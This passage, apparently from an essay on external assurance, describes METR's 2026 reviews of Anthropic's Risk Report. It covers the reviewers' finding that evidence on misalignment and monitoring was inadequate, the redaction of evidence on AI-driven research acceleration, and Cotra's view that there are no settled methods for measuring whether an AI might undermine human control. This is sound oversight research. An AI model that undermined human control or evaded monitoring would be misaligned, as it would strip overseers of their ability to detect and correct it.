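Three METR researchers then examined the argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

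Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

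More access helped, but it made the evidence harder to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, used extensive internal data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on a judgement that METR itself found difficult.

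The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. So even with detailed access, the reviewers couldn't settle whether the models had crossed a threshold set in advance.

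Reviews like these can still improve a company's case. METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. But Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" such claims, because companies don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control.

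Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models couldn't do enough damage. A company deciding whether to defer to an AI also couldn't rely on that reason, because an AI able to take over safety research and strategy would be far more capable. The company would have to rely on the evidence about alignment, which the reviewers found inadequate.
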